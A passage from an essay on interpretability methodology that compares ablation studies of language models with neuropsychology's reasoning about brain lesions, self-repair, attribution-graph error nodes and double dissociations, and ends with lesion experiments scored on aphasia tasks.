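For language models, universality covers two assumptions, that a result holds in other models and that it holds on other prompts given to the same model. Neither is safe to assume, but researchers can test both by repeating an analysis on other models or prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but found none. Haiku may still produce the word in much the same way each time, using similar but not identical features. Even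 so, a researcher who had seen only one prompt could not have known which features would be active on the next.

### Whether a model has separable parts

Fractionation depends on which parts a researcher ablates, and single neurons are often a poor choice. Ameisen and colleagues explain that models are thought to represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so to spread each concept over many neurons. Ablating one neuron would then slightly damage many concepts without removing any. The model could still have separable parts, but they would be features rather than neurons. Testing whether an ablation is selective requires measuring its effect on a wide range of other tasks as well as on the task of interest.

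Modularity is harder to test, but one approach is to check whether the effects of ablations add up. Let D(A) be the fall in the score of the right answer when a researcher ablates component A. If A and B contribute independently, then

D(A and B) = D(A) + D(B).

A difference between the two sides means that the components interact. This does not necessarily refute modularity, because separate modules can interact too. For instance, if A passes its result to B, ablating either one may stop the whole process, in which case ablating both does no further damage.

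McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found some independence between the layers of a language model, since ablating one layer usually affected only a few later ones. They also found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated for it. This compensation, which they named the Hydra effect, is a problem for the assumption of transparency.

### What counts as reorganisation

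Neuropsychologists disagree about how much change after an injury is compatible with transparency. Fischer-Baum and Campana discuss patients who have lost a region on the left side of the brain that responds to written words. When these patients read, the matching region on the right is often more active than it is in other people. This could happen in four ways:

- The right side always had a weaker route for reading, which the patient now depends on.
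- The right side has taken over the lost function at no cost to its own.
- The right side has taken over the lost function but now does its own job, such as recognising faces, less well.
- The patient has developed a new way of reading that healthy people don't use.

Fischer-Baum and Campana argue that only the last of these clearly violates transparency, and that there is no evidence that it happens. The two kinds of takeover can mislead researchers about where a function is located in the brain, but the function itself is still a normal one.

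Kosslyn and Intriligator call transparency "patently false", illustrating this with a patient, RV, who had damage to the left frontal lobe. RV saw shapes made by filling in cells of a grid and took longer over the more complex ones, which healthy people did not. When the researchers removed the grid lines, complexity no longer made a difference, although RV was no faster overall. This result counts against the natural inference that RV had lost a component that detects lines and corners. They suggest instead that the injury had slowed RV's system for recognising shapes, so the answer now came from a different system, which records the locations of filled cells and is too slow to have an effect in healthy people. They accept that other explanations are possible.

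If this explanation is right, RV meets Fischer-Baum and Campana's standard for transparency, since both systems existed before the injury. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether transparency requires only that damage creates no new components, or also that the surviving components go on contributing as they did before.

An ablated language model nearly always meets the first requirement but often fails the second. It meets the first because ablation leaves the rest of the model's weights unchanged and gives it no chance to learn.

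### Self-repair in language models

Self-repair is the tendency of later components to make up for part of what an ablated component did. Researchers first noticed it in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, where "backup" heads started copying the correct name after the usual heads were ablated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied self-repair on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They measured a head's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the score of the correct next token, not counting its effects through later components. Suppose this is 0.5. If ablating the head lowers the token's score by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. They ablated heads one at a time in models of several sizes and families, using up to a million tokens, and found self-repair in all the models.

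The repair was usually incomplete, and for any given head it varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for removing the head, so the model did better without it. The neurons responsible also varied between tokens. For one head in Pythia-160M, each neuron in the last layer was among the ten biggest contributors to the repair on at most 16% of the tokens examined. An ablation on a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of how much a head usually matters, because the same head could seem far more or less important on another prompt.

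Rushing and Nanda identified two causes, one of which is normalisation. Before a model scores the possible next tokens, it rescales its final activation to a standard size. Ablating a head often makes this activation smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. They estimated that the amplification makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, and warned that the figure is rough.

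The other cause is that some components counteract earlier ones. In their example, an early component adds x to a token's score, and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. If a researcher ablates the first component, the second no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 0.3x, although the first component contributed x.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, though Rushing and Nanda had doubted this. They had four models judge whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activity in steps towards its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, rather than ablating the neurons outright, and measured how much other components contributed at each step.

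The other components' contributions changed roughly linearly as the signal weakened, whereas emergency backups would have stayed at their usual level until the signal became weak enough and then switched on. This was true of 68 of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, and 52 of the 68 worked against the main neurons. So these components were already opposing the verdict in the intact model, and ablation only removes that opposition. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation. Their estimate isn't directly comparable with Rushing and Nanda's, because they altered one or two neurons on a single task, whereas Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of whole heads on general text.

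If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair supports transparency in the weaker sense, because the ablated model contains no new mechanism and its components follow the same rules as before. But a researcher who uses the drop in score to measure the ablated component's contribution will still get the wrong number.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* covers one task with one-word answers, and other work has found backups that make a large difference. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured 0.97 logits of repair after ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL (a logit is the raw score that a model gives a token). Other components supplied 0.51 of this by changing their contributions, not counting the heads known to suppress the model's predictions. The same study also found compensation after storing some of Pythia-410M's weights less precisely, without ablating anything.

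Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. In the intact model, the logit for the right name was 2.57 higher than the logit for the wrong one. Ablating the three main heads that copy the name reduced this gap by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

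Gong and colleagues also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component in the measurements that researchers usually make on an intact model, because neither has any effect while the main component is present. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and look for candidates whose effect grows. This ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking was no better than chance, which suggests that the backups are specific to the heads they replace.

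Neuroscientists have used similar logic. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on temporary and permanent lesions, animals have only temporary difficulties after losing either of two brain areas involved in eye movements, but lasting difficulties after losing both. Fischer-Baum and Campana cite stroke patients who recovered an ability and then lost it after a second stroke on the other side of the brain. In each case, the first lesion alone would have made the damaged area look less important than it was.

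Rushing and Nanda argue that finding a circuit only requires knowing which components matter, and that a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that partial repair won't hide them. This argument is weaker when the repair is nearly complete, as it is for the three IOI heads.

### Silenced birds and lesioned birds

Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed this in zebra finches, whose males learn a song and then repeat it with little change. They studied the brain area Nif, which sends signals to HVC, an area essential for song.

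When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug, the birds soon sang again, but their songs now resembled the babbling of young birds. This would normally suggest that Nif helps to produce the song. But when the researchers permanently destroyed Nif in other birds, those birds resumed singing two days later with nearly the same songs as before. They had not sung in between, so they could not have relearned the songs by practising.

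To find out what happened in those two days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC fell sharply and some of the first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the song was back to normal, and the pattern of activity in HVC had largely recovered. HVC could evidently produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing its input. The researchers suggest that its neurons adjusted their excitability to make up for the loss.

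Researchers found a similar result in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex severely disrupted this skill, but rats with permanent lesions there could still perform it when tested several days later. One rat underwent both procedures and showed both results.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the finch experiments with self-repair in language models. In both, the effect of an intervention depends on the target and on how the rest of the system responds. They conclude that an intervention can show that a component is causally relevant without showing its role. To identify the role, researchers should say in advance what they think the component computes, and predict which later quantities will change and which won't.

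However, silencing Nif made it look more important than it was, whereas self-repair makes a head look less important. Ablation in a language model can produce either error. It resembles the drug more than the permanent lesion, because the model has no time to adjust. If the ablation puts the model into an abnormal state that makes later components fail, the researcher may attribute their function to the ablated component. Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding ablation with zeros, which disturbs the size of the activations most.

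Normal behaviour after damage doesn't guarantee a normal mechanism. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers blocked inhibitory neurons in the HVC of finches for a long period. The birds' song recovered, but the neural activity underlying it only partly returned to its earlier pattern.

### When the researcher studies a substitute

An attribution graph describes a more readable replacement for the model, so conclusions about the real model require a further assumption, that the replacement matches it closely enough on the prompt in question. Studies of patients don't need this assumption because the neuropsychologist tests the patient directly.

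To build the replacement, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time. The transcoder uses features, only a few of which are active at once. When it replaced the MLPs in their 18-layer model, the resulting network predicted the same next token as the original on only about 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, but a replacement that differs from the model this often still can't substitute for it.

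This is why the researchers correct it separately for each prompt, adding back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output at every layer and position. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same technique, notes that the match with the model holds only for the given input, because the corrections are specific to that input. The corrections also guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the two networks work in the same way.

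Each correction appears in the graph as an error node. Error nodes influence other nodes, but nothing in the graph influences them, so they "pop out of nowhere", as Ameisen and colleagues put it. No one can interpret them either. If an important step passes through an error node, the graph shows its effects but not its causes.

Sometimes error nodes hide everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little scrambled text in training.

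Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of influence from the prompt to the output that passes through no error nodes. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's direct input that comes from non-error nodes, averaged across nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.

The replacement score is usually lower because losses accumulate along a path. If 90% of the input at every step came from features, a three-step path would retain about 73% of its influence, and a five-step path about 59%.

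*CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for making these graphs, also reports both scores.

| Graphs | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues: one prompt, 18-layer model | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| *CLT-Forge*: GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*: best of four designs, 100 prompts | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Between a fifth and two fifths of the influence in these graphs passes through at least one error node. The table can't be used to rank the methods because the models and prompts differ.

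A worked example should come with the scores for its own prompt, because an average over many prompts may be a poor guide to a particular one, as the malware request shows. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) checked its replacements on the prompts it was studying. It did not find a certain kind of circuit in its smallest model. A poor replacement is a less likely explanation for this, because the replacement gave the same next token as the model 98.7% of the time.

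Even a perfect match in output would not prove that the replacement uses the model's mechanisms. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the model and its replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but they diverged increasingly over later layers. The researchers also ablated every feature in the attribution graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the strength of influence shown in the graphs. An attribution graph is thus a reasonable guide to which features affect which others, but it is less reliable for effects many layers away.

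The two scores also don't measure what the graph leaves out by design. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how Haiku picked 1945 as the correct year, because that step depends on attention, which the method holds fixed.

One way to avoid error nodes is to build the graph from the model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues did with Llama. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph with all the neurons has a replacement score of 1, since it replaces nothing. But such a graph is too large to read. In the study's tests with a practical number of active neurons or features per token (10 to 100), one kind of transcoder scored higher than the neurons and another did not.

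## What follows when one ability fails and another survives

Even if transparency, universality and Caramazza's other two assumptions all hold, a researcher must still work out what a patient's losses imply. Suppose a stroke takes away one ability and leaves another intact, a pattern called a dissociation. The two abilities may depend on different parts of the mind, or they may depend on the same part, with the lost ability needing more from it. Neuropsychologists have tried to tell these possibilities apart since the 1950s. Researchers have the same problem when they ablate part of a language model and find that only one skill gets worse.

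### Two patients with opposite memory problems

Davies's *Double Dissociation* describes an argument that the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber made in a 1955 article. Damage to the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. Teuber pointed out that even if patients with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes might serve both senses, with vision more vulnerable to damage, rather than being specialised for vision. Karl Lashley had reported a similar pattern in rats. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, but destroying as much as 50% didn't affect its ability to run a simpler one. Lashley thought that one brain area can support both complex and simple functions, and that damage may limit only the complex ones.

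Teuber's remedy was to look for a double dissociation, which he defined as one patient performing normally on task I and badly on task II, and a patient with a lesion in a different place doing the reverse.

The best-known example comes from research on memory. Surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of H.M.'s brain, and afterwards he could not commit new events to long-term memory. His short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. This pattern fitted the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which information has to go through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. H.M. had lost something else that long-term memory also needs.

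The same theory implies that anyone with a bad short-term memory must also have trouble forming long-term memories. After a severe head injury, K.F. could recall only the first of two digits, but still learned new material for the long term as well as normal. When Tim Shallice, who later studied K.F., first heard of the case, he said it was theoretically impossible.

K.F.'s case was enough on its own to refute the theory, just as H.B.'s was enough to refute the claim that a severe phonological impairment always disrupts the reading of nonwords. H.M.'s case matters for the further claim that short-term and long-term memory depend on different components. K.F.'s case alone could be explained by a single memory system that does both jobs, if repeating digits is the more demanding one. That explanation is hard to reconcile with H.M.'s case, because he found repeating digits easy but could not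 form new memories.

Davies notes that cognitive neuropsychologists have since dropped Teuber's requirement that the lesions be in different places. They are more interested in what components the mind has than in where those components are in the brain.

### Resource artefacts

A resource artefact is a dissociation that arises because one task is harder than the other, even though both use the same parts. Suppose tasks A and B depend on the same resource, and A needs at least 50% of the normal supply while B needs at least 70%.

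| Resource left after damage | Task A (needs 50%) | Task B (needs 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Normal | Normal |
| 60% | Normal | Impaired |
| 40% | Impaired | Impaired |

A patient with 60% left can do A but not B. No amount of damage will produce a patient who can do B but not A, since anyone with enough for B has more than enough for A. Chater and Ganis give running and walking as an everyday example in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*. Many people can walk but not run, while presumably nobody can run but not walk. Finding a patient who can do B but not A therefore rules out this simple explanation.

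Real scores are rarely all or nothing, and this creates a trap that Shallice described. Suppose performance on task II falls in proportion to the damage, while performance on task I holds up well at first and then collapses. Two patients with different amounts of damage to the same system might score as follows:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with 70% of the resource left | 95% | 70% |
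| Patient with 20% of the resource left | 5% | 20% |

The mildly damaged patient does better on task I than on task II, and the severely damaged patient does better on task II than on task I. A single resource explains this pattern, although it looks like a double dissociation. The evidence is that the mildly damaged patient outscores the other on both tasks.

To rule out the possibility that both tasks depend on a single resource, two patients have to be compared on each task. Patient A must beat patient B on task I, and B must beat A on task II. If there were only one resource, and more of it never made performance worse, A's better score on task I would mean that A had more of it left, so A would do at least as well as B on task II. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites two patients who meet this condition. CAV read more abstract words correctly than PW (55% versus 13%),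 but PW read more concrete words correctly than CAV (67% versus 36%).

### What Glymour's diagrams can and can't distinguish

Passing that test excludes one explanation. It would be more useful to know which theories a researcher could tell apart given every patient who might ever turn up. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, worked this out for some simple cases. Glymour, a philosopher, represents a theory of the mind as a diagram in which arrows join inputs to outputs by way of internal nodes. An ability is a pairing of inputs with an output, such as a heard word with speech. The analysis starts from seven assumptions:

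- Information never returns to a node that it has already left.
- A patient either has an ability or lacks it.
- All healthy people have the same diagram, which is universality.
- Damage only deletes nodes or arrows, which is a form of transparency.
- An output that no process activates counts as a failure.
- An ability needs every path between its input and its output, so losing any one of them abolishes it.
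- Every possible combination of damage eventually occurs in some patient.

Glymour concedes that some of these assumptions are unrealistic. Most models of the mind include feedback, and language models often have more than one route to an answer, as Haiku does on the Dallas prompt. But Glymour is partly trying to find the limits of what can be identified, and alternative routes would only make a diagram harder to identify.

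Two of Glymour's diagrams illustrate the reasoning. In graph 2, two inputs lead to one central node, which leads to two outputs, so all four abilities depend on that node. Graph 3 adds an arrow straight from input 1 to output 1, and the ability that links these two needs both that arrow and the path through the node.

Glymour leaves the inputs and outputs abstract, but input 1 could be a heard word, input 2 a written word, output 1 speech and output 2 writing. The four abilities are then repeating a word, taking dictation, reading aloud and copying. A patient might be unable to repeat heard words but able to do the other three. Taking dictation requires the arrow from hearing to the node, and reading aloud requires the node and the arrow from it to speech, so all of these must work. In graph 2, repetition needs only these parts, so the patient should be able to repeat words. Graph 2 is therefore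 wrong. Graph 3 can account for the patient, who has lost only the extra arrow.

There are 15 ways to lack at least one of the four abilities. Graph 2 allows nine of them. Graph 3 allows the same nine plus this patient's, so only a patient with this combination could show that graph 3 is right and graph 2 is wrong. The patient can do this without being half of a double dissociation. Glymour agrees with Caramazza that what matters is which combinations of abilities occur, whatever researchers call the pattern.

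The argument depends on the node either working fully or failing completely. Glymour next allows for partial damage and lets some abilities need more of a node's capacity than others. If repetition needs 80% of the node's capacity and the other three abilities need 60%, damage that leaves 70% abolishes only repetition. Graph 2 can then account for the patient whose case had refuted it.

| Assumption about the node | Can graph 2 explain the patient? | Can graph 3? |
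|---|---|---|
| It works fully or not at all | No | Yes |
| It can be partly damaged, and repetition needs it most | Yes | Yes |
| It can be partly damaged, and another ability needs it most | No | Yes |

The last row assumes that only the node can be partly damaged. If arrows can be too, graph 2 can explain the patient in even more ways.

So whether the case is decisive depends on an assumption about how demanding each ability is, and the researcher can't check that assumption by looking at the patient. If copying were the most demanding ability, graph 2 would allow a patient who had lost only copying, and the same goes for the other two abilities. A researcher who doesn't know which ability is the most demanding has to allow for all four patients, and so can't reject graph 2 because of any one of them. Glymour concludes that identifying modules this way depends almost entirely on making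 a good case about how much each ability demands. Glymour doesn't think the field is in vain, but thinks this is where its arguments need the most work.

### Two tasks that share all their parts

A double dissociation can occur even if both tasks use exactly the same modules. Glymour's example is a system that names rectangles and ovals. Every shape goes through module 1 and then module 2, but module 1 finds rectangles easier to process and module 2 finds ovals easier. In numbers, the system might need this much of each module:

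| | Module 1 | Module 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To name rectangles | 50% | 70% |
| To name ovals | 70% | 50% |

If damage leaves 60% of module 1, the system can name rectangles but not ovals, and if it leaves 60% of module 2, the reverse is true. This is a perfect double dissociation, and it passes the test of comparing patients on each task, although no part is specific to either shape. Davies calls such cases complementary resource artefacts. The researcher can conclude that there are at least two modules, but not that the system can do either task without one of them.

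*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) describes a similar case in a network trained to map a word's spelling to its meaning. A forward pathway produces a rough meaning, which a loop of "clean-up" connections then refines. All words use both pathways, but concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract ones, so the loop helps them more. According to Davies, removing 20% of the connections from the spelling units severely impaired the reading of abstract words and relatively spared concrete ones, while removing 70% of the connections to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more. The same contrast in the patients CAV and PW might have suggested that the mind has one module for concrete words and another for abstract ones.

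Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the dispute about it is mostly over terminology. The two pathways contribute to different degrees to concrete and abstract words, and whether that makes them modules depends on the definition. This seems right, but the choice of definition matters in practice. A researcher who reports a "concrete-word module" leads readers to expect abstract words to survive its destruction, but in Plaut's network every word uses that pathway.

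Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tested whether a simpler network, with fewer places for a division of labour to develop, would behave in the same way. Their network connects spelling units directly to meaning units, and the meaning units to each other. They made ten copies of each of ten trained networks and treated the resulting hundred as patients, removing between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most of the networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. So damage to one set of connections was enough to produce both patterns. However, their criterion was lenient, because a network counted as having a deficit for concrete words if its error on them was at all greater than its error on abstract words.

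### Double dissociations by luck

The networks of Malharin and colleagues differed because the damage was random. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that chance alone can explain some double dissociations. They trained a network to form the plurals of nouns and the past tenses of verbs, both regular ("house", "houses") and irregular ("mouse", "mice"). All the words went through the same 200 hidden units. Some psychologists believe that people handle regular and irregular words by different mechanisms, partly because some patients have more trouble with regular words and others with irregular ones.

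Juola and Plunkett damaged one trained network 1,065 times, each time restoring it and then removing a different random 3% of its connections. Since the network and the amount of damage stayed the same, any differences in the results came from which connections were removed. Scores on each type of word formed a rough bell curve. Some lesions spared irregular nouns and badly damaged regular verbs, and others did the reverse. For most of the comparisons Juola and Plunkett plotted, such opposite pairs were easy to find at the edges of the distribution. They suspect that patients in published studies often come from the edges too, because doctors and journals take an interest in unusual cases.

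Some of this scatter may come from the small number of irregular nouns in the test. The network got only 20 of the 26 right before the damage, so each of those it later got wrong lowered its score by five percentage points. An error on one of the more than two thousand regular nouns hardly made a difference.

A later study by Plunkett and Bandelow, which Davies describes, used a similar network and removed 1% of the connections in each of 13,720 lesions. Under a strict definition, which counted performance as intact at 95% or more of the undamaged level and impaired at 50% or less, 126 of the damaged networks kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, and one did the opposite. This is a double dissociation, but a very lopsided one. Plunkett and Bandelow suggest that two separate routes would probably have produced the two patterns in more equal numbers. If so, the frequency of each pattern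 is better evidence about structure than the fact that both occur.

Bullinaria is more sceptical about what these simulations show. In very small networks, a single unit can matter so much that it acts as a module, and removing it can produce a dissociation in either direction. When Bullinaria and Chater gave their networks many more units, the double dissociations disappeared, leaving only single dissociations in which regular items survived more damage than irregular ones. Bullinaria allows that a double dissociation can still occur when irregular items are common and regular items rare. Frequent training and regularity both protect an item from damage, and damage can weaken the two kinds of protection at different rates.

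### An objection and a reply

Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, objects to the inference using food allergies rather than networks. One person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns. The same digestive system handles both foods, apart from some small chemical differences, yet by the usual reasoning each would have its own. Two tasks could likewise share almost all their machinery and each have one tiny component of its own. Knocking out either component would produce an extreme dissociation.

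In another of Chater's examples, writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the legs and the right hand. Someone who injures their right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write with it. Someone who injures their legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. The tasks differ only in which injury they have a backup for. Language models have backups too, such as the extra name-copying heads in GPT-2 small. If two tasks relied equally on a component but only one had a backup, ablating the component would make it look specific to the task without the backup.

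Chater and Ganis tested the inference from selective damage to separate modules on a system they understood completely, a circuit of seven logic gates that computers use to store one bit. The circuit can either repeat each incoming letter or hold one letter and ignore the rest. They cut each wire and broke the gates in various ways. Five lesions abolished repetition alone, nine abolished holding alone and 16 abolished both. A neuropsychologist who saw only these results might infer one module for repeating, one for holding and perhaps a third that chooses between them. The circuit has no such modules. Its closest equivalents are a group of gates that admits the input and a group that stores it, and both tasks use both groups. Researchers who ablate language models also have complete access to the parts, but this example shows that access alone doesn't make the inference safe.

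Davies replies that neuropsychologists never claimed, or never needed to claim, that separate modules follow logically from a double dissociation. Like other scientists, they infer the best explanation of the evidence, and that explanation may turn out to be wrong. Teuber did once say that "conclusive proof" requires double dissociation, but Davies quotes a commentator who had rejected this reading by 1968. On this view, the networks added to the explanations a researcher has to consider but didn't refute the method.

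Davies also answers Glymour. It would be asking too much to demand a method that is guaranteed to find the right diagram, when all that researchers need is evidence that shifts the balance between theories. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the shift. Let T₁ be the theory that one route serves both tasks, T₂ the theory that there are two routes, and DD the observation of a double dissociation. Then

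Pr(T₂ | DD) / Pr(T₁ | DD) = [Pr(DD | T₂) / Pr(DD | T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)].

The ratio in the first bracket is the shift, and Davies calculates it for an imaginary brain with only two locations. If one route serves both tasks, the probability that two patients will form a double dissociation is 0.001. If there are two routes (T₂), there is an even chance that each has its own location or that both are spread over the whole brain. If each has its own location, the probability is 0.1 for patients with lesions in different places and zero for patients with lesions in the same place. If both are spread over the whole brain, the probability is again 0.001. When the two patients' lesions are equally likely to be in the same place or in different places, the average probability under T₂ is 0.0255, so a double dissociation multiplies the odds of the two-route theory over its rival by 25.5. If the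 researcher knows that the lesions are in different places, as Teuber required, the odds are multiplied by 50.5.

This is strong evidence, but it may not be enough. Someone who initially thought one route was 100 times more likely than two would still favour one route by about four to one. The figures are also invented, and the most important is the 0.001. Two shared modules with opposite demands, like those in Glymour's example, might produce double dissociations far more often than that. If they did so as often as two separate routes would, the ratio would be 1 and the observation would favour neither theory. Davies is right that the inference doesn't have to be a deduction, but its strength still depends, as Glymour said, on how much each task demands of each part.

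Chater doesn't dismiss evidence from patients either, and thinks even a single dissociation can be powerful if whole classes of theory can't reproduce it. The patient K.F. is a good example.

### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, showed that a single process can mimic even a double dissociation, and proposed a stricter pattern instead. The test for a single resource described earlier assumes that more of the resource never makes performance worse. If a process helped one task and hindered the other, weakening it would lower one score and raise the other, and two patients could then show a double dissociation even though only one process was involved. This is a realistic worry for networks, since some of Juola and Plunkett's lesions improved performance on a type of word, and ablating certain heads in Pythia improved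 its performance on IOI.

A reversed association combines two observations. Between one pair of conditions, the scores on both tasks move in the same direction, and between another pair they move in opposite directions. These invented scores for a language model are an example:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 90% |
| After ablating part X | 60% | 60% |
| After ablating part Y | 40% | 75% |

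Ablating X lowers the scores on both tasks. Ablating Y gives a lower score on task 1 than ablating X does, but a higher score on task 2. Suppose both scores depended on a single process, and each either always rose or always fell as that process grew stronger. The scores would then always move in the same direction or always move in opposite directions. Here they move in the same direction when X is ablated, but in opposite directions when Y is ablated instead of X, so at least two processes must be involved if each score responds in this way.

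This conclusion is more secure than the one from a double dissociation, but it establishes very little. It doesn't show that each task has its own process. Kadlec and van Rooij show in *Beyond Existence* that, contrary to what Dunn and Kirsner had thought, it doesn't even establish that the two processes can vary independently. In their counterexample, one process has strength *p* and the other has strength −*p*², so the first completely determines the second. Suppose the score on task 1 is the sum of the two strengths, *p* − *p*², and the score on task 2 is the second strength alone, −*p*². As *p* rises from 0 to 0.5, the score on task 1 rises from 0 to 0.25 while the score on task 2 falls from 0 to −0.25. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 1, both scores fall. The scores therefore show a reversed association even though the two processes can't vary separately.

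### What an ablation study needs

The same considerations apply when a researcher ablates part of a language model, finds that performance drops on one task but not another, and wants to claim that the two tasks depend on different parts of the model.

The damage should be increased in steps. Removing a component completely doesn't rule out a resource artefact, because an attention head may belong to a larger group that serves both tasks. Ablating the head then damages only part of the group, and the easier task survives on what is left. Removing more and more of the group, as Malharin and colleagues did with connections, would show whether the spared task soon fails as well. In *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar approach for research on unconscious perception. They vary a condition in steps, plot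 one measure against the other and look for a stretch where one rises as the other falls. They say the measures can be insensitive, like a barometer that sometimes sticks, as long as they don't systematically move the wrong way. The Pythia heads show that scores after an ablation can't always meet this condition, and where they don't, it is safer to look for a reversed association.

The tasks should also be equally difficult for the intact model, which equal accuracy doesn't ensure. In Bullinaria's simulations, the items a network learned first ended up furthest from the threshold between a right and a wrong answer, and they survived the most damage. A model could likewise score 100% on two tasks while preferring the right answer by 6 logits on one and by 2 on the other. An ablation that lowered both margins by 3 logits would make the model fail the second task but leave its accuracy on the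 first unchanged. Researchers should compare the margins as well as the scores.

Differences in training frequency can mislead in the same way. Marchman trained a network on verbs and concluded that irregular ones withstand damage better than regular ones. Bullinaria traced this to the training data, in which irregular verbs appeared up to 15 times as often. In Bullinaria's own network, common irregular items survived better than regular items 20 times rarer, but at equal frequency the regular items survived better. Someone who compared a language model's performance on capital cities and obscure chemical compounds could likewise attribute a difference to subject matter when it was due to training frequency.

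Finally, the study needs the reverse case, another ablation that impairs the spared task and spares the impaired one. Each task's score should be lower under the ablation that impairs it than under the other ablation. Teuber's condition is easy to meet in a network, and Juola and Plunkett note that a researcher can lesion the same network repeatedly until the average effect is clear. Random ablations of the same size would show how often a difference this large arises by chance.

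In Olah's essay, a game-playing agent stopped seeing one kind of enemy after researchers ablated some of its features. This is a single dissociation. It would be a double dissociation if ablating other features stopped the agent from seeing a different kind of enemy but not the first. Even then, the agent might use most of the same machinery to see both.

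## Lesion experiments on language models

Several research groups have lesioned language models in ways that resemble brain damage, and most tested the damaged models on tasks from aphasia clinics. None of the studies below used tasks that were equally difficult for the intact model, so some of their contrasts could be resource artefacts. They did control for other explanations, such as one lesion doing more damage overall than another.

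### Attention and feed-forward lesions

Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a feed-forward part, the MLP. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* compares the effects of damaging the two. In five models with about a billion parameters each, the researchers set 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. Each layer has seven such matrices, four for attention and three for the MLP.

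The damaged models answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery. Some prompts required describing something, such as a happy childhood memory, and others required picking a word, answering yes or no, or repeating a phrase. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each of the 112,426 answers for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning or missing function words.

Feed-forward and attention lesions did about the same amount of damage. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after feed-forward lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions. The mix of symptoms differed slightly, with unclear meaning, for example, 2.7 percentage points more common after feed-forward lesions. The overall distance between the two symptom profiles, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared differences in symptom rates, was 3.7 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.7). When the lesions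 removed a whole matrix, the distance was 8.1 points.

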